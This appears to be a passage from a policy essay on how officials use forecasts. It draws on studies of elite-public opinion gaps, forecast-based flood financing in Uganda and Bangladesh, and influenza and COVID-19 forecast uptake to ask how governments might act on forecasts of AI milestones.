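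In *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, Guntermann and Lenz (2022) found that this result survived most of their checks. When they dropped 23 unsuitable comparisons and pooled similar ones, the share that differed after correction rose to 23%. Their main worry was that few of the treatments had any effect. Only 28 clearly changed the public's answers, and only 30 the elites'. A treatment that changes neither group's answers can't show whether the groups would respond alike to one that did. The public responded differently from elites to 63% of the 30 treatments that clearly changed elites' answers.

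That 63% is probably too high. Many of the elite samples were small, so some of the 30 treatments will have looked powerful by chance, and in those cases a gap between elites and the public would also appear by chance. The 88% doesn't measure how similar the two groups are, since studies often find no difference only because their samples are too small. Guntermann and Lenz cite an estimate that the average political science study has only an 11% chance of detecting a real effect.

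Results from the public are therefore a reasonable but weak first guess about officials. The warning from Guntermann and Lenz applies, for example, to the American survey experiment on job automation, because dates that did not change the public's views on policy might still influence a minister who has a budget.

Kertzer also compared the opinions of 5,741 foreign policy leaders with those of 20,479 members of the public, using surveys from 1975 to 2018. The two groups' answers matched much better once he adjusted for demographic differences. The unadjusted correlation was 0.38 in 2016, but the adjusted correlation was at least 0.76 in every year. Kertzer attributes many of the gaps in attitudes to who the elites are rather than to their expertise (abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?*, 2020). If so, staff at an AI institute that hires young engineers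 may have different opinions about AI from defence ministry officials, even if both groups have read the same forecasts.

A person's role might matter more than their status. The political scientist Curtis Bram ran five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, and found all three groups similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. Politicians in very competitive districts were more willing. This suggests that what officials stand to lose affects their choices, but the experiments did not test how they respond to risk. The climate experiment came closer to testing this, and its negotiators may have resisted the forecast more than other policymakers did. But neither study followed the same people before and after they took a job, so the role may attract people who already think that way.

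### Are the decisions alike?

Six features of a field affect how officials can use its forecasts. The entries here are generalisations, and each has exceptions.

| Field | When forecasts come due | Tested model of the causes? | Usual lead time | Can officials undo what they do? | Who supplies the forecast, and what they gain | Does acting change the forecast event? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
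| Weather | Daily | Yes | Hours to two weeks | Usually | Public weather services, which need a name for accuracy | No |
| Humanitarian aid for floods | Daily for river levels, every few years for severe floods | Yes, though not adjusted to every river | Days to two weeks | Not the payments, but each is small | Public forecasting centres, which gain little from a payout | No |
| Epidemics | Weekly | Partly, since behaviour is hard to model | One to four weeks | Mostly, at a cost | Universities and health agencies, which gain funding and reputation | Yes |
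| Intelligence | Months to years | Rarely | Weeks to years | Not after a military strike | Government analysts, whose careers can suffer from visible mistakes | Often |
| Climate | Decades | Yes | Decades | Policies yes, past emissions hardly at all | Mostly publicly funded scientists | Yes |
| AI | Months for test scores, not yet for AGI | No | Months to decades | Laws yes, the release of an open model no | Companies with products to sell, non-profits with grants, expert panels | Yes |

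Forecasts are easiest to use for weather. *Environmental prediction, risk assessment and extreme events* describes forecasts that gave Bangladeshi villages up to ten days' warning of floods in 2008. In interviews with over 100 households, farming families reported average savings worth about $190, in a country where the average income was about $470 a year. Villagers saw floods often enough to learn how useful the forecasts were, and an imam they trusted explained at prayers how to read the warning flags.

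No other field matches AI forecasting in every respect. AI forecasters, like intelligence analysts, have no tested model to rely on, and governments can change the event they are trying to foresee, as they can with epidemics and climate. Unlike a weather service, a company that forecasts an AI milestone can also help bring it about, by spending more to reach it sooner.

A finding from another field should apply to AI if the features that produced it are also present in AI, so asking which field AI resembles most is of little use. Humanitarian aid and epidemics are good tests because officials in both have had to decide how to respond to a probability.

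### Paying before the flood

Aid agencies have usually paid out after a disaster, even when they had good warning of it. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015) notes that 11 months of warnings preceded the 2011 famine in southern Somalia. Funding stayed at 47% of the appeal's target for several months, then passed 100% within two months of the famine declaration. Donors disliked paying for something that might not happen. Nobody was clearly responsible for acting on a warning, and anyone who did act could expect to be blamed if the disaster never came.

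Their remedy was for an agency to settle the argument beforehand by agreeing on a forecast probability, an action, a source of money and a person responsible. When the forecast passes the agreed probability, the agency releases the money.

To choose that level, the agency goes back through old forecasts and counts what would have happened at each possible trigger. A hit is an action followed by a disaster, a false alarm is an action with no disaster, and a miss is a disaster without an action. The correct alarm ratio is

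hits/(hits + false alarms).

In a British pilot, flooding followed 9 of 36 rainfall advisories (25%). British emergency responders said that if flooding followed fewer than 70% of advisories, they could do no more than raise awareness.

This invented example is for a region that had 36 floods during the years covered by its old forecasts. Each action costs 1 unit. The last two columns show the total gain if each well-timed action averts a loss of 2 units, and if it averts 5.

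| Trigger | Actions | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Share of actions in vain | Gain if a hit averts 2 | Gain if a hit averts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64 | 30 | 34 | 6 | 53% | −4 | 86 |
| 50% | 24 | 18 | 6 | 18 | 25% | 12 | 66 |
| 80% | 10 | 9 | 1 | 27 | 10% | 8 | 35 |

A high trigger wastes little money but misses most of the floods. Lowering it from 50% to 20% adds 40 actions, of which 12 (30%) are hits. The lower trigger is therefore better when an action costs less than 30% of the loss it averts. The same rule sets the action threshold for protecting the power grid.

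But agencies don't set triggers by this sum alone. In a Red Cross project in north-eastern Uganda, disaster managers said how many times out of ten they would be willing to act in vain (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2016, *Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action*). They settled on about five for handing out water purification supplies, digging drainage trenches and moving food to high ground. They dropped evacuation because about a quarter of them would not accept evacuating people in vain even once. In the invented example, managers with the five-in-ten limit would reject the 20% trigger even for a measure that averts losses worth five times its cost, because 53% of the actions taken at that trigger are in vain.

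Officials who apply the same limit to AI will reject many measures that are worth their cost. The grid protection was worth buying at any probability above 10%, but a government that buys it at 10% will, nine times out of ten, have prepared for something that didn't happen. An aid agency can point to the floods it correctly anticipated over ten years, but a minister has only one grid and one milestone, and may leave office before anyone knows whether the money was well spent.

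The Ugandan project also took into account how long each measure lasts. Trenches divert water for about 90 days, so a flood that comes weeks after the forecast date still counts as a hit. AI officials could use the same method. If a government trains evaluators for a milestone expected in 2028 and the milestone arrives in 2030, the forecast was wrong but the training was still useful, provided the evaluators haven't left.

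Local data were very limited. One project area had one river gauge and eight recorded floods. The project went ahead anyway, and in November 2015 a forecast triggered the release of money for the first time. Flooding was later reported in one of the areas.

### One payout and its results

*The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a larger payout, which the World Food Programme (WFP) made along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh in July 2020. The trigger had two stages. On 4 July, forecasts gave more than a 50% chance that the river's flow would exceed its one-in-five-year level for three days running, and WFP began phoning households to check their details. On 11 July, a forecast for five days ahead put the water 0.85 metres above the government's danger level, which committed WFP to paying.

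It sent each of 23,434 households enough money for about two weeks' food, on average seven days before the flood peaked locally. The year before, cash had arrived 100 days after a severe flood peaked.

Pople and colleagues compared these households with others on the same lists who got nothing because they had no working account with the one mobile payment company WFP used. Three months later, children in households that received money were 5% more likely to have eaten at least three meals the previous day, and adults reported 18.7% higher life satisfaction. These households had also been more likely to move people and livestock to safety. But WFP didn't assign households to the groups at random, and people with a working account may have differed in ways nobody measured. The study also compared early cash with no cash, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the timing.

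*Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of timing in a randomised trial. Villages in Nepal and Bangladesh received the same sum either around the flood's peak or at least a month later. Before the second group was paid, the early group scored 2.4% higher on a measure of diet and showed fewer signs of depression. Afterwards the groups were about equal, so early payment had helped for a time without leaving people worse off later. Anticipation Hub's *Acting early but to what end* adds that the size of the payment matters. In Nigeria, $400 let families reinforce their shelters before a flood, which they couldn't have done once it was under way. The trial's payments were worth about $115 in Nepal and $41 in Bangladesh.

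Severe floods followed the forecasts in all of these evaluations, so none of them measured what a false alarm costs. Christian and colleagues also chose the recipients in both groups before the flood, so their trial leaves out the money an agency wastes when it pays the wrong villages. And because officials had committed in advance to a rule that triggered the payments, the evidence doesn't show how they would have weighed the forecast on the day.

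### What health officials did with epidemic forecasts

Health officials mostly had no such rule. *Assessing the Use of Influenza Forecasts and Epidemiological Modeling* (Doms, Kramer and Shaman, 2018) reports a 2015 survey of 39 American public health practitioners whose jobs included dealing with influenza outbreaks. Twenty-five knew that influenza forecasts existed, and 18 had seen one in the past year. Seven said that they or their colleagues had looked at the forecasts from Columbia University, where the researchers worked, and two had used them in a decision. One changed how they communicated with the public and prepared a healthcare facility, and the other said the forecasts supported a regional risk assessment.

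Uptake among practitioners in general was probably even lower, since people interested in models were more likely to answer. But ignoring the forecasts may have been sensible at the time. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had held the first national influenza forecasting challenge only in the 2013–14 season. According to *Results from the centers for disease control and prevention’s predict the 2013–2014* challenge, none of the nine teams got every feature of the season right, and the forecasts needed more work before policymakers could rely on them.

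Officials found forecasts much harder to ignore during COVID-19. *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers* (Christen, Ombajo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 143 people in 46 countries, most of whom had taken part in or advised on COVID-19 policy, and interviewed 13. Forecasts had most effect when they showed whether a threshold had been crossed and the decision was yes or no. One policymaker described the question as whether to order more tests or sign off on vaccines. In Iceland, forecasts of hospital admissions helped officials justify rapidly expanding intensive care, and in Malawi they guided where to put treatment centres.

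Late or missing data and unexplained forecasts held officials back. In lower-income countries, some officials resisted foreign models, which they saw as imposed without consultation. Knowing the modellers' earlier work was among the most common reasons for confidence in every income group. By contrast, 72% of respondents in high-income countries said a clear statement of uncertainty gave them confidence, compared with 23% in low-income countries. These percentages are rough because Christen and colleagues found respondents largely through professional networks and asked them to recall events from up to five years before.

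Fear of blame also appears in *Use of Modeling to Inform Decision Making in North Carolina* (Johnson, Biddell and colleagues, 2022), which analysed interviews with 19 people who ran organisations during the pandemic, including four local public health directors. Most were wary of making a decision that would draw criticism if their local model turned out to be wrong. Some compared several models for reassurance, and others used a model as a "gut check" on what they already believed. Some took more cautious measures when a worst-case projection exceeded their resources. One health director complained that the models covered the whole state, while her county's numbers were moving in the opposite direction.

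These are officials' own accounts, and stronger evidence is scarce. More than 90 teams contributed to the American COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which predicted cases, deaths and hospital admissions up to four weeks ahead. Yet *Data generation and modeling during COVID-19* describes the evidence that such projects helped decision-makers as limited and largely anecdotal. Even so, in a survey reported in *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse*, 45 of 50 American states and territories said that predictive modelling would be useful in the next emergency. The influenza survey suggests, however, that officials may want forecasts but make little use of them.

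Epidemic forecasts are also hard to grade once officials act on them. If modellers predict 1,000 hospital admissions, the government closes schools, and 400 people are then admitted, the forecast may have been wrong or the closures may have worked. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* therefore distinguishes a forecast of what will happen from a scenario. AI forecasts will be hard to grade for the same reason if governments slow development because a milestone is predicted for 2027 and it then doesn't arrive.

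### Which findings carry over

Officials are likely to be overconfident about AI too. Friedman found overconfidence in officials from more than 40 countries, on questions that had little in common, and AI should be no exception. They may even be worse calibrated on AI, because people learn to be less sure by finding out that they were wrong, and the outcomes of long-range AI forecasts aren't known yet. How overconfident officials are about AI is unknown. Staff who regularly make and score forecasts might do better, as the Canadian intelligence analysts did.

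Officials will probably also misjudge how uncertain an AI forecast is, but they are unlikely to repeat the development workers' mistake of paying too little attention to the width of a confidence interval. The development workers saw tidy results from two studies of one programme, while an AI official sees the LEAP panel and the AI Futures Project disagree by decades and could easily make the opposite mistake of deciding that nobody knows anything. The COVID-19 survey doesn't settle this, because people who say they value statements of uncertainty may still ignore them when they decide.

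The preference for flexible measures is likely to carry over to domestic preparations. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency games looked for steps that would help no matter who had attacked, and the Ugandan managers kept the trenches and dropped the evacuation. Both groups avoided actions they would regret if they had misjudged the situation, and AI officials have the same reason to avoid them. *Five levels of famine prevention* describes a similar "no regrets" policy among aid agencies, which accept some wasted spending in order to act on time. It is doubtful that the preference extends to dealings between rival states, because officials who see AI as a race may feel the same pressure to escalate as the players in Cyber Surprise.

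Weak uptake is the finding most likely to apply, since it has appeared in very different fields. American intelligence analysts rarely cited their own prediction market, few influenza officials used forecasts, and donors waited for famine in Somalia. The same causes also recur: nobody had to act on the forecast, the question didn't match a decision, and a false alarm could damage a career. *How mathematical modelling can inform outbreak response vaccination* reports that policymakers most often complain that models don't address the situation they face. AI forecasts mostly share that defect, because a date for AGI doesn't correspond to a decision an official has to make. COVID-19 suggests that uptake can rise when a crisis is under way and the forecast bears on an order someone has to sign. With AI, waiting for a crisis could leave too little time for any measure that takes two years.

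For most measures, it is unknown whether agreed triggers will work as well for AI. Flood triggers rely on three conditions that don't hold for AI: forecasters gain little from a payout, the river doesn't respond to the payment, and there have been enough past floods to count false alarms. A trigger based on something officials have already observed depends less on these conditions. *Five levels of famine prevention* describes Kenya's Hunger Safety Net Programme, which pays more people larger sums once drought passes a set threshold. A capability trigger works in much the same way, but rainfall is much easier to measure than what an AI model can do.

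Triggers are more likely to work for cheap preparations, such as hiring evaluators or listing whom to call, than for restrictions on AI developers. A flood payout in Bangladesh costs little per household, and only the donor loses by it. Restrictions on AI developers would have opponents with money and lawyers, who would dispute whether the trigger had been reached. Flood payouts provide no evidence about how well a trigger works under that kind of opposition.

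### Is AI too different for any comparison?

A sceptic could object that findings from other fields should not be applied to AI officials. Floods and influenza return every year or so, but AGI will arrive once, if at all. On this view, even a perfect study of flood officials would only describe people who get repeated chances to act on forecasts. No model of what causes AGI has ever passed a test. AI may also speed up its own development, which would make past rates of progress a poor guide just when officials need one. The people with the best evidence also have the most to gain from what governments believe.

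This objection is strong against anything that depends on a long record of forecasts, such as a trigger set by counting false alarms. It is much weaker against findings about people. An official who is overconfident about NATO budgets doesn't become well calibrated when the subject changes to AI. Officials who fear blame for an unnecessary evacuation will also fear it for an unnecessary shutdown.

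Short-range forecasts of AI milestones can also be checked against results, and some of LEAP's already have been. AI forecasters have a short record, but so did influenza forecasters in 2013, and within seven years the COVID-19 hub was publishing forecasts that anyone could check a few weeks later. An AI institute could likewise record its short-range warnings and count its hits and false alarms.

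Measuring how often warnings about AI milestones prove right would take years. If half of 100 warnings proved right, the long-run rate would probably lie between 40% and 60%. With only eight warnings, the same as the number of floods on record in that part of Uganda, the range would be about 16% to 84%. An institute that tracked 30 milestones a year would need more than three years to reach 100. Those 100 milestones would also provide less evidence than 100 floods, because one new model can settle a dozen forecasts on the same day, so the outcomes are not independent.

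Governments could use short-range milestones to learn how their own officials respond to forecasts, which they can't learn from studies of floods. Suppose an institute gives a 30% chance that AI will pass a particular hacking test within a year. The minister pays for extra defences, and AI doesn't pass. The next time the institute reports 30%, it will find out whether the minister pays again. Sceptics can still object that a good record on test scores doesn't make someone a good judge of AGI, and the 2022 tournament gives that objection some support.
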